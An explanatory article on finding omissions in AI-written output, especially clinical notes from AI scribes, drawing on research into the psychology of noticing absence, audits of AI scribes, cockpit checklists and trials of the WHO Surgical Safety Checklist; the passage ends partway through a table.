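# Checklists, structured reading and completeness prompts for finding what AI output leaves out

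## What it takes to notice that something is missing

Completeness review means checking a document for what it should contain but does not. People who inspect software, edit scientific papers or prepare aircraft for take-off have long used aids for this: checklists, forms with a labelled space for each necessary item, assigned points of view from which to read, and lists of facts drawn from the original material. People who check the output of AI systems are now interested in the same aids. These systems write summaries, reports and medical notes in fluent prose, which gives readers few hints that anything is missing.

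An omission is something that the output should contain, judged by a stated standard, but does not. A commission is something in the output that is false, altered or unsupported. A reviewer who suspects a commission can point to the sentence and compare it with the evidence, but there is no sentence to point to when something has been left out.

The definition includes the words "judged by a stated standard" because an omission exists only relative to a reference standard, meaning whatever determines what the output should contain. Nobody calls a weather forecast incomplete for leaving out tide tables, because nobody expects a forecast to include them. The standard may be the source material for the output, the request that called for it, or a norm for documents of that kind.

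### A note with four gaps

An invented example shows the differences. A man of 67 phones his clinic about a cough. He says that penicillin gives him a rash and that he takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The doctor tells him he probably has a chest infection, prescribes clarithromycin, an antibiotic outside the penicillin family, and promises to phone again but doesn't name a day. An AI scribe, which drafts the clinical record from a recording of the consultation, produces this note: "Cough for five days. Chest infection. Takes simvastatin. Started clarithromycin for seven days. Will phone to review."

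The note reads well. It also has four gaps.

| Missing from the note | What the call contained | Reference standard that reveals the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The penicillin allergy | The patient stated it | The source: the recording or its transcript |
| "Probably", before the diagnosis | The doctor said it | The source, if the reviewer compares wording as well as topics |
| The date of the follow-up call | A promise to ring, with no day | The clinic's form, which requires a date |
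| The risk of muscle damage when a patient takes clarithromycin with simvastatin | Nothing | A norm of safe prescribing, which a pharmacist would know |

Even a careful reviewer who compares the note with the recording will notice that the allergy and the word "probably" were left out but miss the date and the drug interaction, because nobody mentioned either on the call. The clinic's form is a norm for the document, and it is also part of the request if the clinic gave it to the scribe as an instruction.

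The lost qualifier is partly an omission and partly a commission, because a word from the call is missing and the sentence left behind is firmer than anything the doctor said. Clinicians' own notes have the same fault. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, describe a clinician who said "I think you've got a little contusion" but whose note recorded a definite diagnosis. They had AI models compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, and the models found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the 53 notes from British primary care, missing facts made up 56 per cent of the discrepancies. No clinician confirmed the overall rate, and a good short note leaves out much of what people say in a consultation. The result may therefore reflect the strictness of using a transcript as the reference standard at least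 as much as carelessness by clinicians.

### Why gaps are hard to see

Experiments on learning and attention suggest that people find it hard to use absence as information even when they are paying attention. Rassin's *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* describes one such pattern, the feature-positive effect, as a difference in learning in which people and animals detect a link between two things that are both present more readily than a link between the absence of one thing and the presence of another.

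Reberg and Leclerc (1977), in *A feature positive effect in conditioned suppression*, found the effect in rats. They measured how well a rat had learned a danger signal by how much the signal made it stop what it was doing. In one arrangement, signals A and X together meant that a shock was coming and A alone meant safety, so the presence of X was the warning. In the other, A alone meant a shock and A with X meant safety, so the absence of X was the warning. X fully determined whether a shock was coming in both arrangements, but the rats learned faster when its presence signalled the shock than when its absence did.

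*Sequential search asymmetry* (2017) reports a related imbalance in hearing. Listeners heard runs of tones and responded whenever a rare target run came up. They took significantly longer to respond when the target was a flat run than when it was a run with a change in it. In vision, a circle with a line through it stands out at once among plain circles, however many there are, but finding one plain circle among circles with lines takes longer as the number of circles grows.

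None of these tasks is much like reading a clinical note, and the tone result concerns speed. But they make it plausible that a feature that is present attracts attention by itself, while viewers have to search item by item to notice that one is missing.

Research on consumer judgement comes closer to the reviewer's position, since participants form an opinion from a description they have read. The relevant finding is omission neglect, an insensitivity to information that the description lacks. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment in which 171 students read four comments about a touring bicycle. Some students read about its cornering, riding comfort, frame strength and styling; others read about its components, warranty, weight and ride. After 90 seconds the experimenters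 took the comments away and asked the students to list the four to eight attributes that matter most in evaluating a bicycle.

On average, the students listed 2.25 of the four attributes they had just read about and 1.23 of the four that only the other students had seen. The comments were assigned at random, so the difference cannot come from some attributes mattering more in a bicycle. The students had taken their criteria from the description they read. The gap was widest among the 91 who knew least about bicycles (2.31 against 1.00). Among the 18 who knew most, it was smaller (2.22 against 1.78) and no longer statistically significant, but 18 people are too few to show that experts are unaffected.

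Sanbonmatsu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people read either a few or many favourable facts about a camera. Those with little or moderate knowledge of cameras rated it about as highly, and about as confidently, whether they had read few facts or many. People who had read only a few facts made more moderate judgements only when they realised that important information was missing.

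Something similar could easily happen with the chest-infection note. It covers a symptom, a diagnosis, a drug and a plan, and a reader who judges it only on those will find it satisfactory. Noticing a gap does not always help either. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) point out in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* that consumers who detect missing information often fill it in by inference and become more confident as a result. A doctor who notices that the note mentions no allergies may conclude that the patient has none.

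### From an open question to closed checks

"Is anything missing?" is an open question because it doesn't specify what to look for. A closed check, such as "Does the note record the patient's drug allergies?", covers one named item and has only two answers, present or absent. The methods in later sections all replace the open question with closed checks as far as possible.

Someone first works out from the reference standard what the output ought to contain, preferably before reading the output, and turns each item into a check. The reviewer then searches the output for each item and marks it "absent" if the search fails. This leaves a written record of each omission, which a colleague can confirm or dispute.

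Some experimental evidence supports deciding on the criteria first. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues found that people who considered their criteria before seeing the product overweighted the information in front of them less and formed less extreme judgements. A list written in advance makes a reviewer do roughly the same thing. Fox and colleagues apply similar reasoning to language-model judges, which are AI models that read an output, usually with its source, and flag problems. These judges do much worse on missing content than on false content, and Fox and colleagues propose that this is because an open question gives a model no text to examine.

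The methods differ mainly in where their items come from. In checklist-based reading, the items are questions about known kinds of defect, collected from experience. A required-element template gives every necessary element its own labelled field, so a gap shows as an empty one. A reviewer can also list facts from the source and look for each in the output. Perspective-based reading is less direct. The reader takes the role of one user and builds something from the document that this user would need, such as a set of tests from a software specification, and notices a missing item when they can't continue without it. In ad hoc reading, by contrast, the reviewer follows no prescribed method and relies on experience.

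A completeness prompt, an instruction to look for what is missing, might help even if it doesn't name any items to look for. In *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence*, Rassin (2014) told participants that the solution to a problem might lie in something being absent, and this reduced the feature positive effect. But those participants were solving a set problem, and a reviewer with a long document still has to think of what could be absent.

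The drawback of closed checks is that somebody must write them. A standing list for telephone consultations would very likely include allergies, and the form supplies the check on the date, but a check on the interaction between clarithromycin and simvastatin gets onto a list only if someone who knows about such interactions puts it there. A list's coverage is the share of important omissions that correspond to an item on it. A list with poor coverage can look complete to its users, as psychologists found with fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. Adherence, the extent to which reviewers carry out the checks rather than just record them as done, separately limits what a list catches.

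### Counting hits and false alarms

Comparing methods requires two rates. The detection rate is the share of real omissions, or of outputs containing one, that a review flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of complete outputs that the review flags as incomplete.

Suppose a clinic has 100 notes, of which 20 lack something important and 80 are complete. A reviewer flags 15 of the 20 incomplete notes and 8 of the 80 complete ones, which gives a detection rate of 75 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Either rate alone can mislead. A reviewer who flags all 100 notes has a perfect detection rate but gives the clinic no information about which notes are incomplete. Telling a reviewer to be more suspicious may raise both rates, in which case the reviewer flags more notes without getting better at distinguishing incomplete notes from complete ones.

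The usefulness of a flag also depends on how common omissions are. If only 4 notes in 100 were incomplete, a reviewer with the same two rates would flag 3 of those 4 and about 10 of the 96 complete notes, so roughly three in four flags would be false. A clinician who sees that many false flags may well stop reading the flags.

The detection rate also depends on whether it is calculated per note or per omission. The chest-infection note has four omissions, so a reviewer who spots only the missing date has detected one flawed note out of one but one omission out of four.

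### How common omissions are in AI-written notes

Most published audits of AI-written clinical notes have found more omissions than any other kind of error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects the figures. Biro and colleagues had junior doctors read scripted consultations to two commercial scribes, and omissions made up 83 per cent of one product's errors and 54 per cent of the other's. The share was 76.3 per cent when Anderson and colleagues played 14 simulated consultations to five products, and 86.3 per cent when Kernberg and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts.

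*One note in three* is itself an audit, and its figure is far lower. Its lead author works at Composo, a company that runs automated evaluations of AI output, and the team has released its prompts and findings so that others can repeat the work. The team ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model checked every note twelve times, eleven times for a different known type of failure and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of those, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 618 findings that survived, 143 (23.1 per cent) were omissions. In one, much like the invented example, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status.

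Part of the difference arises because the two models reviewing the alleged errors had instructions to reject one whenever they could defend doing so. An alleged omission seldom survives that test, because a sceptic can usually argue that the note did not need the fact, whereas a wrong dose tends to survive because anyone can compare two numbers. The models upheld 24.6 per cent of alleged fabrications and only 6.1 per cent of alleged omissions.

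An AI auditor classified the panel's reasons for rejecting 40 of the omissions. By its classification, the panel rejected 42.5 per cent because the fact was not material, 22.5 per cent because that kind of note did not require it, and 25 per cent because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Many of these judgements depend on the reference standard, and another auditor could reasonably count the same facts as omissions. One widely used scheme, which Fox and colleagues cite, ties each fact to its proper section, so an allergy mentioned only under "social history" would count as missing. Asking clinicians does not easily settle such questions. In a separate study that the census cites, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

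Fox and colleagues also measured the effect of strictness. They gave 1,295 of the candidates to one of the two models again and told it to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share it upheld rose from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent. This lenient review found a failure in 96.5 per cent of the sampled notes, compared with 27.8 per cent under the census's full procedure.

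The number of errors changes greatly, but the proportion that are omissions changes much less. Across the four review standards the team compared, omissions made up 22.3 to 33.9 per cent of the errors reviewers upheld, well short of 54 per cent. Strict judging can therefore explain only part of the gap between the census and the older audits. What the reviewers looked for probably matters too. About 31 per cent of the candidates in this sample were omissions before any judging, and a human auditor who reads mainly for missing facts would start with a different set of candidates. The products and consultations also differed.

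Measuring omissions as a share of errors is awkward because the share falls when other errors become more numerous. Ten omissions are 83 per cent of 12 errors but only 25 per cent of 40. The share of notes with at least one omission avoids this problem. The census found a verified omission in 15.4 per cent of notes, close to the 18 per cent reported by Taylor and colleagues, whose physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. The two teams used very different methods, so some of the agreement may be luck.

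### Whether people miss gaps more often than errors

A study of AI-drafted messages to patients gives reason for caution about inferring from the experiments on absence that human reviewers will catch false statements and miss gaps. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the replies contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes: a misspelt medication name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, that offered only general remarks about stomach viruses.

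In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the fault in each of the four faulty replies, and only one physician corrected all four. Five flagged the omission in the ketoacidosis reply. Fox and colleagues, who compare the study with their own results for AI judges, report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. In a survey afterwards, 75 per cent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use.

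Four errors are too few to establish that people find gaps and false statements equally hard to notice. A misspelt drug name is easy to skim past in a way that other false statements may not be, so a different pair of factual errors might have given a different result. The omissions were also ones that reviewers could spot by comparing the reply with the patient's message beside it and applying medical knowledge. Physicians have that knowledge, and judging by the bicycle evidence, it may offer some protection. The penicillin allergy in the chest-infection note is harder to catch because medical training cannot tell a reviewer that this patient is allergic, and the only evidence is one remark somewhere in a telephone call.

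## How cockpit checklists work

Pilots use checklists mainly to catch actions they themselves have forgotten. Histories of the practice usually begin with the crash of Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, just after take-off at Wright Field in Ohio on 30 October 1935. The pilot, Major Ployer Hill, was chief test pilot of the US Army Air Corps and, according to Flight Safety Australia's *One thing at a time* (2018), had flown nearly 60 types of aircraft.

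The board that investigated the crash blamed a locked elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises and lowers the nose. Locks stop the wind from moving such surfaces while an aircraft is parked, and the crew must release them before flight. According to the board's findings, in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash*, Hill had little warning because the lock held the elevator at an angle that raised the nose, an effect that was hard to notice on the runway. In the air, it grew with the square of the speed and tipped the nose up until the aircraft stalled.

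The board left three explanations open: nobody tried to release the lock, the pilot pushed the release handle only part of the way, or he pushed it fully and the mechanism failed. A survivor whose account appears in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935* said that neither he nor Hill had unlocked the controls. He also recalled that the Model 299 had its locks inside, whereas earlier aircraft used a piece of wood with a red streamer as a lock. Anyone who looked at one of those earlier aircraft could see a forgotten lock.

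A checklist item about the locks would have reminded a crew that had forgotten to release them. But it would have caught a half-pushed handle or a faulty mechanism only if someone had checked whether the elevator was free, instead of relying on a memory of pushing the handle.

Checklists became standard in aircraft after the crash, as Myers (2016) recounts in *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists*, but they were already in use before it. Degani and Wiener (1990) mention US Air Service checklists from 1920 in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* therefore slightly overstates the accident's role when it credits the accident with creating the checklist.

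### Reading first or acting first

Crews run checklists in two main ways. In the read-then-do procedure, they follow the list step by step as they work. One pilot reads out an item such as "flaps", the panels on the wings that give extra lift at low speed. The other sets the flaps and announces the setting, and then the first reads the next item.

In the do-then-confirm procedure, the crew first set up the aircraft from memory. One pilot then reads "flaps" from the list as a challenge, both pilots look at the flap setting, and the other pilot calls it out. Most airlines in Degani and Wiener's study favoured this challenge-and-response method or combined it with read-then-do, which they used for stages such as starting the engines.

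The procedures let different errors through:

| What goes wrong | Read, then do | Do, then confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The crew might forget a listed action | The list prompts them to do it | The later check gives them a second chance |
| The reader skips a line | The action probably stays undone | The crew have probably done it from memory |
| The other pilot answers without looking | A wrong setting stands | A wrong setting stands |
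| A necessary action has no line on the list | Nothing prompts it | Memory may supply it, but nothing checks it |
| Nobody starts the list | The crew set up the aircraft without a guide | Nobody checks the set-up |

The second chance is valuable because a mistake remains only if the check also misses it. In an invented example, a pilot forgets to set the flaps on one flight in 100, and the check misses the mistake one time in 100. If the two failures were independent, the flaps would be wrong on one flight in 10,000. In practice, the same hurry can cause both failures, and pilots who expect to see the right setting sometimes "see" it when it isn't there. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) reports that crew observations show checklists to be less effective than people generally assume.

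### Which actions crews forget

Flaps show that some actions are easier to forget than others. Degani and Wiener searched a NASA database of voluntary incident reports from 1983 to 1989 and found no case of an airline or military transport crew landing without extending the flaps. Take-offs without flaps, however, had caused several major accidents.

They attribute the contrast to the feedback pilots receive. During an approach, extending the flaps is part of slowing down and descending, and the pilot feels the aircraft respond. On the ground, an aircraft taxis just as well without flaps, and pilots usually cannot see from the cockpit whether the flaps are out. The Model 299's locked elevator likewise gave no clear sign of trouble until the aircraft was flying. The explanation is plausible, although voluntary reports are an incomplete record, so the search cannot rule out that someone has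 landed without flaps.

Crews also forget actions they have put off. One crew at Denver reached the fuel item before the fuel had arrived, went on with the rest of the list and took off without refuelling. They discovered the mistake about ten minutes later and turned back. According to their report, on about three-quarters of the company's departures from Denver, the fuel arrived after the crew had finished that checklist. Crews there therefore usually could not confirm the fuel item when they reached it, and had to remember to return to it.

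Some pilots had invented their own reminders of unfinished tasks. One kept the checklist card on top of the radar screen until he had completed the checklist. Several at another airline pulled out a retractable compass to remind themselves that the aircraft was waiting for fuel. Like the red streamer on the old wooden locks, these reminders were conspicuous and placed where the pilot would see them before moving on.

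### Order, length and answers

Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews at one airline on 72 flights, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read accident and incident reports. They did not test one layout against another, so their design advice is a set of reasoned recommendations.

They advise ordering items along the path that the pilots' hands and eyes take across the panels, so that a jump in the path hints at a skipped item. The order should also match events outside the cockpit, which would have put the Denver fuel check later. The most critical items should come near the beginning, because pilots tend to call for a checklist when things are quiet, and an interruption becomes more likely as time passes. When these aims conflict, the advice is usually to give priority to the critical items.

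Many airlines instead put the flaps item near the end of the checklist, close to take-off. Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth after taking off without flaps. Its crew had reached the flaps item after a delayed engine start, while hurrying to avoid holding up the runway. Degani and Wiener call weaknesses like this "resident pathogens", a term borrowed from the psychologist James Reason, because they lie unnoticed in a system until they combine with another failure. They also suggest repeating one or two critical checks just before take-off if a change of runway could alter the correct setting, although repeating many items could make crews take the whole list less seriously.

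A longer checklist covers more but raises the risk of skipping an item. Two airlines flying the Boeing 757 had 50 and 13 items on their lists for the period from engine start to just before take-off. Degani and Wiener cite an estimate from nuclear power plants of one error per 100 items when a checklist has no way to tick items off. At that rate, and if errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be about 40 per cent for the longer list (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and 12 per cent for the shorter one. With ticking, the estimated rate falls to three errors per 1,000 items, which would reduce the chance for the longer list to about 14 per cent.

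Those figures come from another industry and show only the rough size of the effect. They also don't account for the 37 items that the shorter list doesn't check. For the 757, Boeing listed only steps whose omission would directly harm normal operation, and left out anything the aircraft's alert system would announce. Some airlines didn't trust the alerts enough to leave those items out. A short list also doesn't guarantee that crews will read it. The authors suspected that one airline's brief 757 list tempted crews to run it from memory.

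An interrupted checklist is hard to resume because a paper card doesn't mark the reader's place. Some airlines told pilots to call "hold" and name the item where they stopped, but the pilots said they rarely did. Many kept a thumb beside the current line, which works only while the thumb stays there. One airline required crews to start again from the top, which is reasonable only for a short list. The paper also recommends a spoken "checklist complete" as the last printed item, so that both pilots know no items remain.

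Degani and Wiener found that many checklists accepted "checked" or "set" as the answer to an item, which a pilot can say without looking. One tired crew confirmed their speed settings as "checked and set" and discovered during the take-off run that the settings were for landing. Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots state the actual value instead, such as "flaps fifteen".

Two cases in the same study suggest that this helps less than it might appear to. On the Delta flight, the first officer gave a specific answer about the flaps ("fifteen fifteen green light") within a second of the challenge, but the flaps were not out. On a hot day, another crew calculated that they needed flap setting 5, then set their usual 1 and confirmed 1 on the checklist. Their answer matched the aircraft but not the calculation. To catch both errors, a pilot has to read the value from the aircraft and compare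 it with the value the flight requires.

### Checklists that sense the aircraft

Myers, drawing on research at NASA, lists four kinds of error that electronic checklists should reduce: losing track of the current item, skipping one after an interruption, postponing one and forgetting to return, and saying that an item is done when it isn't. A screen that keeps the crew's place and shows unfinished items helps with the first three. The checklist needs information from the aircraft to catch the fourth.

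*Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) explains that the Boeing 777's checklist senses the positions of many switches and selectors. A sensed line turns green only when its item is in the required state, and the words "CHECKLIST COMPLETE" appear only when every item is finished. The screen also shows the next list in the normal sequence, which matters because a crew can skip a whole list. In 1987, the crew of Northwest Flight 255 at Detroit went on to the take-off checklist without running the taxi checklist, which contained the flaps item. The aircraft crashed and 156 people died.

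Early experiments found fewer errors with electronic checklists than with paper ones. Degani and Wiener describe a 1980 study in which a computer display that dimmed finished items led to fewer errors and faster work than paper. In a 1982 flight-simulator study, an electronic list that received feedback from the aircraft's systems reduced errors, but crews completed the paper list faster. Myers also cites an unpublished Boeing simulator study that found 46 per cent fewer errors with an electronic list than with paper.

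Boorman tried to estimate how many real accidents electronic checklists would have prevented. Two Boeing employees examined 81 accidents between 1978 and 2001. For each, they estimated the probability that a checklist error had occurred and the probability that an electronic list would then have prevented the accident, and multiplied the two. For example, an accident with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 counted as 0.4 of an accident prevented. The total was 8.3 for an electronic list with no connection to the aircraft's systems, 15.2 for the 777's version, and 19.5 for a version that also warned crews who had not completed the take-off or landing list. Boorman acknowledges that the two assessors, who both worked on the electronic checklist, were not impartial, and the totals depend on their judgement. The ranking is more believable than the numbers, because each version adds protection against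 errors that the previous one misses.

Automation can also weaken the crew's own checking. In *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones, using twelve airline crews who flew a routine four-leg trip in a simulator. One electronic version sensed completed items but still required the crew to acknowledge each one. The other marked them complete without any action by the crew. The study reports evidence of a possible drawback when a checklist fully duplicates the crew's monitoring.

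In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared paper with two kinds of electronic checklist during a simulated engine shutdown, and crews who worked from memory with crews who worked from the list. Their results suggest that crews gather less information when they act from memory or when the checklist encourages them to rely on its account of the aircraft's state instead of looking at the system itself. They warn that this could lead to dangerous errors. A list can therefore reduce skipped items and still make pilots less likely to notice that a sensor, or the list, is wrong.

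### Checking your own actions and reviewing someone else's document

A cockpit checklist is an action checklist, used to prompt people to do things or to confirm that they have done them. Each item is a closed check that pilots answer under unusually good conditions. Designers can work out in advance which settings an aircraft needs. Pilots know what each item means and usually intended to do it anyway, so reading its name may be enough to remind them. They can normally compare the answer with a lever or gauge and correct a mistake immediately.

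A review checklist guides a search through a document, often one that someone else produced. Suppose a reviewer of the chest-infection note asks, "Does the note record the patient's drug allergies?" and finds nothing. A reviewer who never heard the call cannot fill that gap from memory and has to go back to the recording. A standing list also cannot name every fact that a particular call might contain, and the reviewer has no gauge that shows whether a vague sentence about follow-up is good enough.

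Cockpit checklists prompt pilots about their own work, and surgical checklists mostly do the same for surgical teams. Evidence that these checklists reduce forgotten actions therefore doesn't show that a checklist helps reviewers find omissions in AI output. The do-then-confirm procedure is closer to document review because it adds a separate inspection after the work, but the pilots are still inspecting an aircraft they set up themselves.

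The warning about electronic checklists applies more directly. If an AI system drafted the note and displayed "allergies: recorded" beside it, a reviewer who accepted the display would be trusting the system instead of checking the note, much as a pilot might trust a green line without looking at the flaps.

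## Clinical trials of checklists

Surgical teams also use spoken checklists, and researchers have measured their effects on patients as well as on forgotten steps. The best known is the World Health Organization (WHO) Surgical Safety Checklist. Teams go through its 19 items in three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room.

### What the team says aloud

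One person, often a nurse, runs the checklist. According to WHO's manual for it (2009), this coordinator asks the right team member about each item and should hold up the operation until the team has dealt with it. For most items, as with cockpit checklists, the team does the task first and then confirms that it is done.

| Pause | Items that guard against an omitted act or fact | Items that prompt conversation |
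|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic ("sign in") | Patient's identity, consent, procedure and site; mark on the site; check of anaesthesia machine and drugs; working pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood; known allergies; difficult airway; risk of heavy blood loss | None |
| Before the first cut ("time out") | Patient, procedure and site again; antibiotics within the last 60 minutes; essential scans on display | Introductions by name and role; the surgeon's critical steps, expected duration and blood loss; the anaesthetist's concerns; the nurses' report on sterility and equipment |
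| Before the patient leaves ("sign out") | Name of the procedure; counts of instruments, sponges and needles; specimen labels | Equipment problems; main concerns for the patient's recovery |

The items in the middle column are mostly closed checks. If the patient has not had preventive antibiotics in the last hour, for example, the team gives them before the surgeon cuts. The allergy item can reveal missing information rather than a missed action, because a coordinator who knows of an allergy can tell an anaesthetist who has not heard about it. WFSA's *Patient Safety*, a resource for anaesthetists, describes a near miss that the team could have avoided by checking allergies at sign in.

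Most of the conversation items are open questions. A surgeon who has to describe the "critical or non-routine steps" may mention a danger that the people who wrote the list could not have anticipated. But WHO also allows the surgeon to answer that the case is routine, and the anaesthetist to reply, "I have no special concern regarding this case." A tired team can give those answers as automatically as a pilot says "checked". WHO still advises hospitals that adapt the list to keep the team discussions. It also advises them to limit each pause to five to nine items and one minute, and it doesn't claim that the list is comprehensive.

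### Fewer deaths in eight hospitals

The first large test of the list took place in eight hospitals in eight countries, from a university hospital in Seattle to a district hospital in rural Tanzania. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) followed 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the list and 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The death rate in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11 to 7 per cent. Complication rates fell in both richer and poorer countries.

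The team also measured omissions by recording whether staff carried out six safety steps for each patient, including assessing the airway, giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2 to 56.7 per cent, so staff still missed at least one step for more than four patients in ten. The share who received antibiotics on time rose from 56 to 83 per cent. Three hospitals had also moved the antibiotics from the ward, where delays were common, to the operating room, so better memory does not explain the whole rise.

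One hospital improved far more than the others. Its complication rate fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent, mostly because wound infections became much rarer. A rough recalculation without that hospital still shows complications falling from about 10 to 7 per cent. Haynes and colleagues found that the overall result remained statistically significant whichever hospital they removed.

It is less clear that the checklist itself caused the improvement. The investigators told each hospital's study leader where its safety practices were weak, then helped to train the staff. No hospital continued without the checklist for comparison. The staff also knew about the study, and people often work more carefully when they know someone is measuring their work (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues reply that the results held whether or not a data collector was in the room. That is only partly reassuring,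 since a team can know it is in a study without seeing an observer.

### Little change in Ontario

A much larger study, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), had a different result. It compared deaths and complications before and after 101 hospitals adopted a surgical checklist, using health records that covered more than 200,000 operations. The hospitals all adopted theirs between June 2008 and September 2010. From July 2010, the Ontario government required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist.

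Adjusted for differences between the patients and their operations, the rate of death within 30 days or in hospital fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent. The odds ratio for death after adoption compared with before was 0.91 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). A ratio below 1 favours the checklist, but the interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect. Complications fell only slightly, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

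No hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more, but with 101 hospitals tested, these differences could be partly due to chance. Unplanned returns to the operating room became slightly less common, while recorded blood clots in deep veins rose from 0.03 to 0.07 per cent. That rise seems at least as likely to come from a change in how hospitals recorded clots, since it is hard to see how a checklist would cause more of them.

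Urbach and colleagues also found no significant reduction in deaths among the roughly 7,700 patients under 18 in each period. Even at the average death rate for all ages, a group of that size would have had only about 55 deaths, too few to detect a modest benefit.

### The dispute over Ontario

Much of the criticism was about whether Ontario's surgical teams had used the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in 92 per cent of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98 per cent after that. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, did not believe such figures. In an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, he argues that the checklist probably failed because teams had not actually used it.

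Taylor, Leitch, Reznick and White make a similar case in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*. They point out that nobody audited the hospitals' figures. Taylor had been surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, and they report that some surgeons there needed repeated reminders to take the exercise seriously. Taylor and Reznick had led the Toronto part of the 2009 study, so they were not neutral, but they had direct experience of how surgeons used the list.

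If the critics are right, the Ontario result reflects the effect of a reporting rule more than the effect of the checks. It would still matter to anyone thinking of requiring a checklist, because teams under such a rule may respond in the same way. Leape opposed the mandate, arguing that regulation works best once a practice of unquestioned value has become normal.

The critics also thought that Urbach and colleagues had looked too soon. Leape doubted that an effect would appear within three months, but the "after" period ran from three to six months after each hospital introduced the checklist. Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods. Haynes and colleagues had started collecting their "after" data in the first week of use. If teams need a year to learn the list, as Taylor and his co-authors suggest, the early improvement in Haynes's eight hospitals is harder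 to credit to the checklist.

Another objection was that low-risk surgery had hidden a benefit for the sickest patients. About 61 per cent of the Ontario operations were day cases, and a fifth were eye surgery. Among emergency patients, the death rate fell from 4.51 to 4.12 per cent. This relative reduction of about 9 per cent was not statistically significant and was close to the reduction for all patients, so there is little sign that the average hid a large effect among emergency patients.

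Taylor and his co-authors made a statistical mistake of their own. One analysis of the fall in deaths had a P value of 0.07, from which they concluded with 93 per cent confidence that 70 people had died because teams did not use the checklist. A P value of 0.07 means that, if the checklist had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. It doesn't give the probability that the checklist saved lives. They were right that a non-significant result does not prove there was no benefit. The interval for the odds ratio includes a reduction of up to a fifth, but not the near-halving of deaths in the 2009 study.

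Urbach and colleagues answered their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). They thought the benefit reported earlier was too large to believe, because it exceeded the combined effect of the checklist's parts and because previous research suggested that perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. Many of the items were already routine in North America. AHRQ PSNet's *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) suggests that checklists may not help where complications are already rare. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was slightly below the rate the eight hospitals reached with it.

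They also argued that before-and-after studies tend to exaggerate benefits. Surgery may be getting safer anyway, and a study that counts only operations with a completed checklist will tend to leave out the riskiest patients, because staff often skip the list in emergencies. A 2026 audit at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, found that staff had not filled in the list for 38 per cent of emergency operations. At one Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell sharply among patients whose teams completed the list and rose among those whose teams did not use it at all. The second group probably contained more patients who were already close to death.

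This selection problem does not explain the 2009 result, however, because Haynes and colleagues enrolled consecutive patients whether or not the team had completed the checklist. Both studies compared earlier patients with later ones, so a general trend towards safer surgery could have made the checklist look more effective than it was. That possibility makes the small change in Ontario less encouraging.

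### Trials with a comparison group

A simple before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of a checklist from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Haugen and colleagues dealt with this in Norway with a stepped-wedge trial, which *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* describes. Surgical units in two hospitals started using the WHO checklist one after another, in random order, until all of them had it. Because some units started before others, the researchers could distinguish the checklist's effect from a trend that affected every unit.

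de Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, collected the results of this trial and 24 other studies of the WHO list, including an Indian trial that randomised 700 patients having gastrointestinal surgery. The two randomised trials both favoured the checklist, but on different measures:

| Study | Complications, without and with the checklist | Deaths, without and with the checklist |
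|---|---|---|
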